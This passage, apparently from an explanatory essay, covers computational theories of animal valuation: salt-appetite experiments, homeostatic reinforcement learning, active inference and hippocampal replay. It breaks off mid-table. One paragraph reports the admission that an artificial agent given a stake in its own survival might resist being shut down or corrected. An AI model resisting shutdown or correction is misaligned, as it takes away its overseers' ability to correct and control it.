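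Some evidence from the brain supports the division. Drugs that block dopamine weaken the pull of a cue, but rats given them can still learn what an outcome is worth in a new state by tasting it. Dayan and Berridge also cite a 1982 experiment in which rats whose neocortex had been removed still revalued what they had learned about salt, so revaluing a salt cue may need only fairly simple machinery deep in the brain. The simplest mechanism they consider is Pavlov's idea that a cue comes to stand in for the outcome by activating some of the same sensory regions. But the substitution is never complete. For example, when the arrival of another rat signals food, a hungry rat approaches and grooms the newcomer but doesn't try to eat it.

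A cue can also affect how often a rat performs an action, which makes the two kinds of evaluation easy to confuse. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* gives a simplified account of a 1983 study by Dickinson and Nicholas. A cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For one group of rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door, while the water door occasionally opened by itself. The other group had the reverse arrangement. The experimenters then made the rats short of salt and kept both doors shut. The need for salt affected how much the rats pressed, but the two groups pressed equally. If the rats had been pressing to get salt, the first group should have pressed more. Perhaps the cage itself had become a cue for salt, and the rats pressed the lever because they were excited.

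Dayan and Berridge also consider, without settling the question, whether cues and actions draw on the same knowledge. The rat may know that an action's outcome is now worth more but be unsure how much more, and so fall back on habit until tasting the outcome resolves the uncertainty. It may be less uncertain about a cue, because it doesn't also have to judge whether its own action will bring the outcome.

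### How soon and how specific

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a different dividing line in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. In his account, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate rules such as "if I am short of salt and about to taste salt, this is good". These regions have no access to the rat's plans and receive only a limited set of bodily predictions, such as salt in the mouth, from the parts of the brain that learn. He proposes that these predictions fade quickly if a delay, a distraction or an extra step comes before the outcome. An innate rule can therefore rescore an outcome only when the rat expects it very soon and the prediction is specific enough to trigger the rule.

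In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew. A rat working for sugar water, by contrast, had to press a lever, walk to the drink, push open a flap and start drinking. While the rat was still at the lever, its bodily prediction of a drink may have been too weak to trigger an innate rule about thirst.

Some of the best evidence for this idea comes from a 1992 study by Balleine, in which rats had to press a lever and open a flap to get food. Rats that learned this while hungry and later returned with full stomachs still pressed often, but didn't go through the flap to the food tray. Rats that learned while well fed and returned hungry pressed slowly but went to the tray often. Only opening the flap depended directly on the rats' present hunger.

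Someone defending the division between cues and actions could reply that the flap is a cue for food and that opening it is a way to approach the food. The flap may also have smelled of food. According to Byrnes, a more careful experiment in 1995 confirmed that experience in the new state matters less for an action just before the outcome than for an earlier action.

Byrnes also retells a story from Dickinson's holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon, but felt nauseous when he got close enough to see it on the stalls.

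How specific the prediction is may also matter. Dayan and Berridge suggest that with long training, the predicted outcome can become more general, changing from one particular food to something like "tasty food". Devaluing that particular food would then have little effect on the cue's value. This could help explain the finding in *Habits in Pavlovian learning* (2026) that learned flavour preferences can resist devaluation after extensive exposure to pleasant tastes.

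*Nucleus of the solitary tract regulation of cue-induced appetitive behaviors* (2026) reports that rats responded less to a food cue after filling up on sugar, but not after filling up on ordinary chow, so their response depended on which food the cue signaled. But these rats, unlike those in the salt experiment, could have learned the food's new value by eating it, because they tasted the sugar as they became full.

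The explanations of Byrnes and of Dayan and Berridge are partly compatible, since cues in the laboratory usually come just before their outcomes. An experimenter could separate them by leaving a gap between the lever and the salt, for example twenty seconds. Byrnes's account predicts that salt hunger would then have less effect on the rats' first response, while a difference between cues and actions alone gives no reason to expect this. Another experiment could let a rat press a lever that immediately squirts salt into its mouth, and test whether salt hunger changes its pressing before it has tasted salt again.

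### Wanting and liking

Berridge and his colleagues distinguish two effects of bodily need. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull that makes an animal approach and pursue something. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting it, which they infer from reactions such as licking the paws or gaping in disgust. They put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which rests on a considered expectation that something will be good. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with the idea that the pull of a learned cue, like the pleasure of food, depends on the state of the body.

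In the salt experiment, both "wanting" and "liking" changed. The rats approached the lever almost immediately, and most also showed "liking" reactions towards the end of its appearance, before any salt arrived. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that salt hunger therefore doesn't separate the two cleanly. They also describe experiments with drugs, which separate them better. Amphetamine, which stimulates dopamine, made rats press harder for sugar while a sugar cue was present but did not increase their "liking" of the sugar.

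The rats in the salt experiment were attracted to the salt lever before salt had ever tasted good to them. So a cue, at least, can gain value without the learning through pleasure that Dickinson and Balleine proposed for goals.

Edmund Rolls does not accept the distinction. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) presents his view that genes or learning specify something as a goal, and that this specification produces both the motivation to seek it and the emotion felt on getting it.

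Dopamine's contribution to salt hunger is also uncertain. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded from dopamine neurons while rats tasted salt. The neurons' activity fell in normal rats but rose sharply in rats short of sodium. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce how much salt the rats drank, although shutting down the whole nucleus accumbens did. After the shutdown, the rats drank less often but just as much each time, which Verharen and colleagues interpret as less motivation but no less pleasure. Because the salt was freely available, the experiment does not show whether a salt cue could attract a rat without dopamine.

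Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, studied the reverse change, from needing salt to having enough. As rats replaced the salt they had lost, their dopamine responses dropped sharply, and their appetite for salt disappeared just afterwards. The timing fits the idea that dopamine responses help update the value of salt, though it doesn't prove that the drop caused the loss of appetite.

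### One step ahead, or none

Zhang and colleagues offer an equation for how salt hunger changes the pull of a cue:

Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned reward of the outcome that the cue signals, and V(s′) is the stored value of what comes later. κ (kappa) is a positive number that depends on the state of the body. If the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1, its natural logarithm, log κ, is 0, and the learned value doesn't change. If r is −1.3 for the salt lever and nothing of value follows, raising κ to 5 makes log κ about 1.6 and the lever's value about +0.3. The value is positive whenever κ exceeds about 3.7.

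For needs that only strengthen or weaken a reward, the model multiplies r by κ instead. Multiplying would not work here, because −1.3 times 5 is −6.5, which makes the lever more repulsive. A negative multiplier would reverse the sign, but it would also reverse the order of preference. If a mild salt solution is worth −1 and a strong one −3, multiplying by −1 makes the strong one worth more. Adding 4 to each makes them 3 and 1, so the mild one is still preferred.

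The equation describes the change in value without explaining how the brain produces it. κ has to rise for salt and not for sugar, so something must already represent which outcome each cue predicts. Dayan and Berridge add that using the equation correctly requires separating the immediate reward from the value of what follows. Knowing these things amounts to having an internal model, although the equation starts from stored values. The equation also doesn't specify how large κ should be. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses a drive to link the body's sodium shortage to the reward.

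Zhang and colleagues compare their model loosely to looking one step ahead, from the lever to the salt. They doubt that "wanting" involves a fuller simulation, because the cue's pull fades almost as soon as the cue disappears, even though the rat still needs salt. A rat that had worked out that salt was now a good goal would presumably keep pursuing it. Dayan and Berridge cite other evidence that this kind of foresight is short. When an outcome's value changes, the value of a cue that directly predicted it changes immediately, but the value of a cue that the animal learned about only through another cue changes less.

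Even one step may be more than the result requires. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, reproduce the rats' behaviour with a program that never predicts the next state. It stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by present need:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

Suppose V₁ is the expected amount of salt and V₂ is the expected amount of sugar. For the salt lever, V₁ is 1 and V₂ is 0. If the weight on salt, m₁, changes from −1 to +1, the lever's value immediately does the same. The program has learned how much salt tends to follow the lever, but not what happens next or when. Storing several values can therefore explain the salt experiment in a way that storing only one can't, as long as salt has a value of its own.

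Millidge and colleagues assume that animals have a built-in value for salt because it is important to survival. Such a value is plausible for salt, food and water, but less plausible for every flavour a rat might meet. The program makes a prediction in the sense used here, because it anticipates a type of outcome and scores it by need. But it does not imagine a future, and the behaviour of the salt-hungry rats does not show that they imagined one either.

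To find out whether they can, an experimenter would have to change which events follow which, as well as what the rat needs. Suppose a light signals the salt lever, and the lever signals salt. The experimenter then shows salt-hungry rats the lever without the light or any salt until they lose interest in it. A rat that can follow the sequence from the light to the lever to the missing salt should then respond less to the light, while a rat that has only stored how much salt to expect after the light should respond as eagerly as before.

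## Agents that must keep a body alive

Thirst, hunger and a shortage of salt all change the value of an outcome, and each will kill an animal that ignores it for too long. Perhaps all basic values come from the need to stay alive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) express a version of this idea mathematically in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They define reward by an outcome's effect on the body, instead of leaving it to the agent's designer.

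### Reward as a fall in drive

An animal's body keeps its temperature, water, blood sugar and other quantities within narrow limits, a process that physiologists call homeostasis. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, each of these quantities has a set point, the level that is best for the animal. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from its set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which the drive falls:

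r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the body's present state, and K is the change the outcome makes to it, such as the energy gained from a piece of fruit.

Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 10, and its drive is the squared distance from that point. Reward is the amount by which the drive falls. At level 4 the drive is 6² = 36. A portion of food that adds 3 raises the level to 7, where the drive is 3² = 9, so the reward is 27. At level 9 the same portion raises the level to 12, past the set point, and the drive rises from 1 to 4, so the reward is −3. The value of an outcome here follows from the state of the body, whereas in the equations for incentive learning and salt hunger the rat had to learn or inherit a value for each state of need.

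The squared distance also makes the animal cautious. At level 4, a guaranteed portion of 3 earns 27, while a fifty-fifty gamble between nothing and a portion of 6 earns 0 or 36, for an average of 18.

One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose the drive is the straight-line distance from the set points for food and water, and an animal is 3 units short of food. If it has enough water, eating 3 units cuts the distance from 3 to 0, a reward of 3. If it is also 4 units short of water, eating the same amount cuts the distance only from 5 to 4, a reward of 1. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need weakens another, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. However, they chose the shape of the drive to produce such effects, so the match only modestly supports the theory.

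### Why later rewards must count for less

Collecting as much reward as possible may sound like a different aim from keeping the body stable. Keramati and Gutkin prove that the two aims lead to the same behaviour, provided that the agent discounts future reward and its body ends up at the set point. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The total discounted reward is

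(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Collecting the terms for each drive gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so if γ is less than 1, it can raise the total only by reducing the second bracket, which is the discounted sum of its future drives.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and an animal at energy level 4 eats two portions that each raise its level by 3. Its drive falls from 36 to 9 to 0, so the meal is worth 27 + 0.9 × 9 = 35.1. If the animal first lets its energy fall to 1, climbs back to 4, and only then eats the two portions, its rewards are −45, 45, 27 and 9, which add up to 23.9 after discounting. Without discounting, both routes are worth 36, so the animal has no reason to avoid nearly starving. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future.

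That explanation depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An agent penalized at every step by an amount equal to its drive would avoid the detour even without discounting. Still, the definition seems to work well in practice. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, 2021) compared several definitions of reward in simulated agents and found that the change in drive performed best.

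The proof also doesn't guarantee survival. If the animal in the example dies at level 0, its drive there is 100, not much more than the 81 at level 1, where it is still alive. In one simulation, Keramati and Gutkin started 100,000 agents 30 units from their set point and let them learn by trial and error for 1,500 steps. None strayed further than 61 units. They take this to show how an animal could learn to avoid extreme states without experiencing them. But these agents couldn't die, and if straying 60 units had been fatal, at least one would have died.

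### Acting before the need arises

Animals often act before their bodies get cold, whereas a thermostat turns on the heating only after a room has become cold. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, daily injections of alcohol lowered animals' body temperature. A distinctive cue came before each injection, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared.

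The theory can explain this because warming up early, although it moves the body away from its set point, prevents a larger deviation later and so earns more reward overall. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the "wanting" model of Zhang and colleagues can't explain it, because the animal's temperature is still normal when the cue arrives, so the animal has no need yet that would change the cue's value. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives fever as another example. A higher temperature is itself a deviation, but it helps the body fight an infection and so return to normal.

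An agent can act early without model-based evaluation. A model-free agent can learn that warming up after the cue has a high value, without representing alcohol. Yoshida and colleagues note that most studies of homeostatic reinforcement learning have used model-free agents. Some organisms act early without learning to. *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* (Van de Cruys, 2017) describes how the gut bacterium *E. coli* responds to the warmth of a mammal's mouth by turning down the genes it uses to live on oxygen, before it reaches the gut, where oxygen is scarce. Evolution has built the link between warmth and low oxygen into the cell.

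Digestion is too slow for an animal to learn from a meal by waiting for its drive to fall. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal instead uses taste and smell to estimate K, the effect the food will have on its body. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes as if it contains energy but has none.

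Keramati and Gutkin also outline a model-based version, in which the agent predicts the taste each action will bring, estimates how that food would affect its body, and values the change according to its current drive. Such an agent could respond to a new need at once. This fits the rats that approached the salt lever, but the agent seems too flexible to explain the rats that had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they would work for it. The theory could account for those rats if they hadn't yet learned what sugar water does for thirst.

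### Simulating an appetite for salt

Two groups have tested the theory on sodium, which the body needs in small amounts. Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, simulated mice that could either drink salt water or do nothing. A mouse short of sodium drank until it passed its set point, stopped, and drank again once its sodium level had fallen.

The simulation also matched a puzzling result in real mice. When experimenters put salt water directly into the stomachs of sodium-depleted mice, the mice drank about as much salt water as mice without the infusion, but a salty taste in the mouth made mice drink less. In the model, the taste represents the sodium the mouse expects to absorb. When the model included two needs instead of one, simulated mice that were short only of water drank mostly plain water but also some salt water, as real mice do.

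Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike the rats with the salt lever, their model can't switch preferences immediately. This limitation comes from the model-free learning, not the definition of reward, because the simulated mouse stores only one value for drinking salt water.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* compares simulated rats with recordings from real brains. The simulated rats were tuned to match one behavioural finding, that when rats short of sodium can choose between sodium and potassium salts, potassium makes up only about a tenth of what they drink. The simulated rats' prediction errors then resembled real dopamine responses. Sodium produced a strong response that weakened over ten doses. Lithium chloride, which tastes like sodium chloride to rats, also produced a strong response, but potassium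 chloride did not.

The model was tuned to behaviour but also fits dopamine data, which is encouraging. However, the main evidence of a good fit is that the differences between model and rats were not statistically significant, and one comparison used only five rats. With so few animals, a test might miss even a poor model's errors. The simulations also yield a new prediction, that rats offered only lithium will drink it eagerly at first and then stop as they learn that it doesn't restore their sodium. An experimenter would have to rule out illness as the reason for stopping, because lithium also makes rats ill.

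### People who could starve in a game

People may try to avoid starving in a game even when starving only loses them a little money. Korn and Bach (2015), in *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*, asked 22 people to play a foraging game. Players started each turn with 1 or 2 points of energy and chose between two places to look for food for one to three days. Each day used up one point. Players knew the chance of finding food at each place and how many points it was worth. If their energy reached zero on any day, they starved and earned nothing for that turn. Players never saw the results of their choices, and at the end they received money for a few turns picked at random.

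Suppose a player with 2 energy points has to forage for three days at one of two places. Each day, the first place has a 40% chance of yielding 3 points, and the second has a 60% chance of yielding 2. The expected energy at the end is almost the same, at 2.53 points for the first place and 2.57 for the second. But a player who finds nothing on the first two days starves, and the chance of this is 0.6² = 36% at the first place and 0.4² = 16% at the second.

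A model that combined expected gain with the chance of starving explained the players' choices far better than expected gain alone. It also did better than standard economic models in which people respond to how spread out the payoffs are or give distorted weights to probabilities. Its advantage over the economic models was less clear, since models that included starvation were the best fit for only 11 of the 22 players.

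Before the foraging game, the same people made the same 480 choices as casino gambles. Each option was a wheel that showed the final payoffs and their chances, with no mention of food or days. The chance of ending with zero also helped explain these choices, but it mattered less than expected gain, whereas in the foraging game it mattered more. The story about starvation may have caused this change. Practice could also have contributed, because everyone played the casino version first.

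Korn and Bach conclude that a biological principle of avoiding starvation influences even choices about money. A more ordinary explanation is that people hate to win nothing. Korn and Bach accept that an economic model with a penalty for winning nothing could describe the same choices, but they see no advantage in such a model.

The players must have made some kind of prediction, because without feedback they had no past results to store. But they may not have looked several days ahead. With the numbers used in this game, the place with the higher daily chance of food was always the one where starving was less likely, so a player could avoid starvation by favouring that place, without imagining what might happen on the second or third day.

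### Simulated animals that can die

In a simulation, programmers can make internal balance almost the only thing an agent values and see what behaviour follows. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues did this in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024). Their simulated animal had four legs and eight joints, and it needed two nutrients, one from red balls of food and one from blue. It sensed its posture, the distance to nearby food and its two nutrient levels. It died if either level went too far above or below the set point.

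The reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the set points, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting the animal's body. The animal received no reward for walking or finding food, so it had to learn both as ways to balance its nutrients.

Yoshida and colleagues then compared the simulated animal's diet with those of real animals. An animal that has only one food, with the wrong mix of nutrients, must eat too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or some of both. Some animals get as close as they can to the ideal diet overall. Others accept an excess of one nutrient as large as their shortage of the other. Still others regulate one nutrient and ignore the second. The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns with the same reward but different metabolisms. In the second case, for example, a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a lack of the other. The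 results show that the same reward can produce quite different habits in different bodies, but they don't show that real animals work this way, because the researchers designed the metabolisms with these patterns in mind.

*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports that agents in earlier work by Yoshida and colleagues did not keep their bodies in balance when they were rewarded only for capturing food. This makes sense, because such an agent gets the same reward for eating when it is full as when it is starving. The paper also describes another of Yoshida's approaches, which bases reward directly on survival by having the agent maximise its probability of surviving over many steps.

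These results don't show that the agents imagine starving. The four-legged animal learned by a model-free method, in which training gradually adjusts a network that turns sensations into movements. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports planning strategies in simulated agents when resources are sparse, but those agents follow policies that optimal control methods or simulated evolution worked out beforehand. Such a policy can prepare for a shortage even if the agent predicts nothing when it acts.

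In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) suggest that an internal model of the world might develop by itself in a "mortal agent", whose basic goal is to avoid death and whose network has a memory of recent events. In other research, networks with such a memory came to behave as if they were model-based, although their training was model-free. Horibe and Yoshida expect a mortal agent to become curious too, because exploring helps it survive. They offer this as a hypothesis and report no experiments.

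### From mortality to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that mortality could lead artificial agents to care about others. They reason that an agent with a vulnerable body must constantly work to avoid states from which it can't recover. Because it can't foresee every danger over a long life, it does best to preserve its ability to influence a wide range of future states, which they call *empowerment*. To do this, it needs a good internal model of the world, its own body and other agents. Since other agents can help or hinder it, it often gains by keeping them able to act too. It may eventually treat reliable partners almost as parts of itself.

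The argument is weakest where it moves from needing others to caring about them. An agent that helps a partner only because the partner is useful has a reason to stop when the partner becomes a burden. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that cooperation usually keeps more options open in the long run, and that the boundary between self and other is flexible. But a claim about what usually happens doesn't cover the very old, the very sick and others who can't return help, and care matters most for these people.

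The experiment they describe as most relevant supports this objection. Two simulated agents each had to keep their own body in balance. They did not help their partner when they could only observe its condition, but they did when its distance from its set point was added as a term in their own drive. Mortality gave the agents a reason to look after themselves, but their concern for the partner came from that term. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) likewise starts from the proposal that helping can arise when one's own welfare is tied to that of others, and studies it in a small simulated world based on experiments with monkeys.

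Giving an artificial agent a reason to stay alive may also be dangerous. Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that such an agent might resist being shut down or corrected. They think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous. They hope a vulnerable agent would share enough of our priorities to accept correction, but they have no experiment that tests this.

### Active inference

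Active inference, a rival theory that grew out of work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no separate quantity for reward. In this theory, an agent's preferences are the states it expects to occupy, and it acts to make those expectations come true. For example, a fish "expects" to be in water, so it swims back when a wave carries it towards the beach.

*Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (Khan and Lowe, 2024) describes an agent with an internal model, called a generative model, of how hidden states of the world cause its sensations and how its actions change those states. The agent also has preferences, expressed as a probability for each sensation it might have. Surprise is the negative logarithm of a sensation's probability, so less probable sensations are more surprising. An agent usually can't calculate surprise exactly,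 so it uses free energy, which is easier to calculate and never smaller than the surprise. It can reduce free energy by correcting its beliefs or by acting on the world.

To choose between plans, the agent compares their *expected free energy*, G, and prefers the plan with the lowest. One common way to write it is

G = −E[ln P(o)] − E[information gain]

Here o is a sensation the plan may bring, P(o) is its probability under the agent's preferences, and E is the average over what the agent predicts will happen. The first term is large if the plan is likely to bring unwanted sensations. The second term lowers the score of plans that would let the agent learn something about the hidden state of the world.

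Suppose an agent's preferences give a probability of 0.9 to feeling full and 0.1 to feeling hungry. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11 and 2.30. A trip that is equally likely to leave the agent full or hungry scores 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.20. A second trip offers the same chance of a meal, but the agent will also learn which of two equally likely paths leads to water. This information lowers the score by ln 2, or 0.69, to 0.51. The agent prefers lower scores, so it takes the second trip.

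Khan and Lowe built a simulated agent of this kind with two needs, energy and company. Its energy fell by 0.03 at each step, and it died when none was left. It preferred not to feel its stomach rumble and, less strongly, not to feel lonely. At each step it could eat, play or explore. The agent regulated its body better over the long term when it also had a simulated stress hormone that responded to its prediction errors.

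An agent that expects to be well fed would soon find it surprising to sit in a dark room where nothing happens, because it would get hungry. This answers a common objection to active inference, that sitting in such a room would be the least surprising way to live.

### Is expected free energy just reward?

If the reward for a sensation is ln P(o), an agent that minimises the first term of expected free energy also maximises its expected reward. Conversely, any list of rewards can be converted into a set of preferences by making each sensation's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward.

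Keramati and Gutkin connect drive to surprise in the same way. They suppose that evolution has made a species occupy each bodily state with a probability proportional to e^(−D), where D is the drive in that state. Surprise then equals drive plus a constant. If the set point is 10 and drive is the squared distance from it, a level of 9 has a drive of 1 and a level of 7 has a drive of 9, so a level of 9 is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as a level of 7. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends their theory to how the brain adjusts learned values to bodily need, and also describes choice and learning as ways to minimise surprise.

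The theories can differ over the second term. A reward-maximising agent that plans well will also seek information, but only if it may lead to more reward later, whereas in active inference information is good in itself. In principle, an experimenter could test whether animals value information for its own sake by offering them information that can't improve any later choice. If they sought it, the result still wouldn't show which theory describes them better, because a reinforcement learning theorist could add a reward for information and get the same behaviour.

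The theories also disagree about whether an animal's expectations explain what it finds rewarding. In reinforcement learning, an animal often visits a water hole because water is rewarding. Van de Cruys argues instead that water is rewarding because the animal expects to be in states where it has water. One objection is that a chronically hungry animal should then expect hunger, yet it still prefers food. Supporters can answer that the relevant expectations are partly inherited, and that chronic hunger doesn't erase the expectation of being well fed that evolution gave the animal.

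This is a reasonable answer, but it uses "expectation" in two senses. The hungry animal predicts that it will be hungry tonight, but in the other sense it "expects" to be full. The prediction needs to be accurate, as Van de Cruys recognises with the example of a rattling sound, from which the listener had better infer a snake, however unwelcome. The other kind of expectation stays the same whatever the evidence, and plays the role that this discussion has given to basic values. Active inference may still be a useful way to combine perception, curiosity and choice in one calculation, but it still needs an explanation of where an agent's preferences come from.

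### Reproduction, sacrifice and music

Both theories give survival a central place, but natural selection favours survival only so far as it helps animals leave descendants. Suppose a mother can save two of her young by taking a 10% risk of death, and will raise four more if she survives. On average, taking the risk saves 2 young and loses 0.4 future young, so selection will tend to favour mothers who take it, though a mother who valued only her own bodily balance would not. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge this limit and mention parental sacrifice as a case where another aim can replace physiological stability.

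They also say that their theory covers only rewards that involve regulating some quantity in the body, and that extending it to social rewards and novelty is still a challenge. Learning can explain some of these rewards. Money has no effect on hunger, but people can learn to value it because it buys food. This explanation works less well for someone who loves music, or who wants their grandchildren to be happy long after their own death. It fails for hunger strikers, who know that they are moving their bodies away from the set point and may die.

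A defender of the theory could add more set points for people, such as one for music or justice, much as Khan and Lowe gave their agent a need for company. But if every new desire can have its own set point, the theory no longer predicts what people will want. Each set point therefore needs independent evidence, such as a body signal that rises with deprivation and falls when the need is met.

Drive reduction alone doesn't explain why people and animals overeat very tasty food, so Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus to the reward that doesn't depend on the drive. In the earlier example, a portion of 3 gave an animal at level 9 a reward of −3. With a bonus of 6 for taste, the reward becomes 3, and the animal behaves as if its set point were 11. The bonus makes the model more realistic, but it means some reward no longer comes from the body's present needs.

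Survival is a better explanation of why many basic values exist than of what animals want. Evolution could have given animals a liking for sweet food because that liking helped their ancestors survive, and a separate attachment to their young because that attachment helped their ancestors leave descendants. An animal with values like these can avoid a crocodile by predicting the bite and scoring it as very bad, without predicting its own death or understanding what death is.

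## A rat pausing at a fork in a maze

The rats that worked less for spoiled food seem to have used a prediction, but their behaviour didn't show when they made it. Brain recordings come closer to showing this. A rat that reaches a fork in a maze sometimes stops and looks down one arm and then the other before going on. Psychologists call this hesitation *vicarious trial and error*, because the rat seems to try out its options without taking them. During such pauses, neurons in the hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory, can briefly represent places further along the arms.

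### Reading a position from neurons

Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells. Each fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Experimenters record where each cell fires as the rat moves around. They can then infer, from the cells firing at a given moment, the place those cells represent.

Suppose cell A fires 10 times a second in the left arm of a maze and once a second in the right arm, while cell B does the reverse. In a tenth of a second, an experimenter records two spikes from A and none from B. Each spike from A is ten times as likely in the left arm as in the right. If the two arms were equally probable beforehand, the left arm is now 10 × 10 = 100 times as probable as the right. With a hundred cells or more, the experimenter can use the same calculation to trace a path in steps of a few hundredths of a second.

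While a rat runs, the decoded position mostly stays close to its real one. The interesting moments are those when the two come apart.

### Sweeps down one arm and then the other

Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that the decoded position could run ahead of a paused rat, down one arm of the maze and then the other. *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) describes their two mazes. One had four T-shaped turns in a row, with food on only one side, and six rats learned new layouts of it over 21 sessions. The other had a single turn, where a tone told the rat which arm would have food, and two rats learned it over 15 sessions. The electrodes were in CA3, a subregion of the hippocampus.

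At the choice points, some place cells fired even though the rat was outside their place fields. Each spike looked like noise on its own, but decoding the spikes together revealed a path sweeping ahead of the rat. These sweeps accompanied vicarious trial and error, and they depended on the task and the rat's experience with it.

In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found a more regular pattern, in which the hippocampus alternated between representing two upcoming paths about eight times a second. This rate matches that of theta, a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity that is strong while a rat moves around. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as the rats neared the decision point but did not appear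 to directly control which path they took.

These results show that the hippocampus can represent a place the rat has not yet reached. A sweep down an arm contains no information about whether the food at the end is worth having, so the results don't show that the rat compares the two arms.

### Paths to a remembered goal

The hippocampus produces another kind of sequence when a rat stops to eat or rest. In brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples, place cells fire in the order they would if the rat were running along a path, but much faster. Neuroscientists call this replay, even when the rat has never taken the whole path.

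In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded replay in four rats, with 103 to 250 active cells in each session. The rats looked for liquid chocolate in a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells. The chocolate appeared first in a random well, which the rat had to find by searching, and then in a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and changed the next day. For the first 19 trials of each day, the random well was new each time, so the rat had to find its way home from a different starting point.

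The eight sessions produced 2,028 replays, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 cm and 2 m. When the rat was away from home, its replays ended more often at the home well than anywhere else. They matched the path it was about to take much better than the path it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the replays still matched its upcoming path, but they featured the home well less.

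This looks much like planning. The rats showed no tendency to face the way they were about to go, so they weren't just representing whatever lay in front of them. But the arena had no barriers, so a rat that knew where it and the goal were needed to know little else about which places lead to which. Pfeiffer and Foster say they don't know whether replay can find the best route around obstacles. And a replay of the coming path may reflect a decision the rat has already made. A rat still comparing options should also represent some that it later rejects.

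### Signs of a score

To evaluate an arm, the rat must also score what it expects to find there. Redish's laboratory looked for this score in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. In 2009, Matthijs van der Meer and Redish reported that some neurons there that fire when a rat receives food also fire earlier, at choice points. Adam Steiner and Redish later found reward-related activity at choice points in the orbitofrontal cortex too. This activity tended to come after the rat turned towards its choice, whereas the activity in the ventral striatum tended to come before. The orbitofrontal cortex may therefore represent what the rat expects from a choice it has already made.

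The striatal activity comes early enough to influence the choice, but a model-free rat could also produce it. The fork regularly comes before food, so it would acquire a high stored value, and neurons that respond to reward might fire for that reason alone. If the neurons are instead evaluating a predicted outcome, their activity should depend on which arm the hippocampus is representing at that moment. It should rise as a sweep runs down the arm with food and fall as the next sweep runs down the empty one.

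Some evidence suggests that the two regions work together during sleep. Carien Lansink and colleagues reported in 2009 that when sleeping rats replayed an earlier task, place cells in the hippocampus tended to fire just before reward-related neurons in the ventral striatum. That order is consistent with the brain working out values in advance, as Dyna does between actions.

### Gain and need

An animal that plans in advance has far more memories than it has time to replay. The gain-and-need rule is a theory of which ones would be most useful. It extends Dyna, which in its original form picks its memories at random, and ranks each memory by

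priority = gain × need

Replaying a memory updates the stored value of one action in one state. *Gain* is how much more reward the agent can expect on each visit to that state because the update changed what it does there. *Need* is how often the agent expects to visit the state, with later visits discounted.

Suppose a rat is one step from a fork, and γ is 0.9. The rat is sure to pass through the fork once, so the fork's need is 0.9. The rat's stored values are 2 for the left arm and 1 for the right, so it would turn left. The table shows three memories that might change those values, and a fourth about a distant fork that the rat has a 10% chance of reaching five steps from now.

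| What the replay would teach the rat | Gain | Need | Priority |
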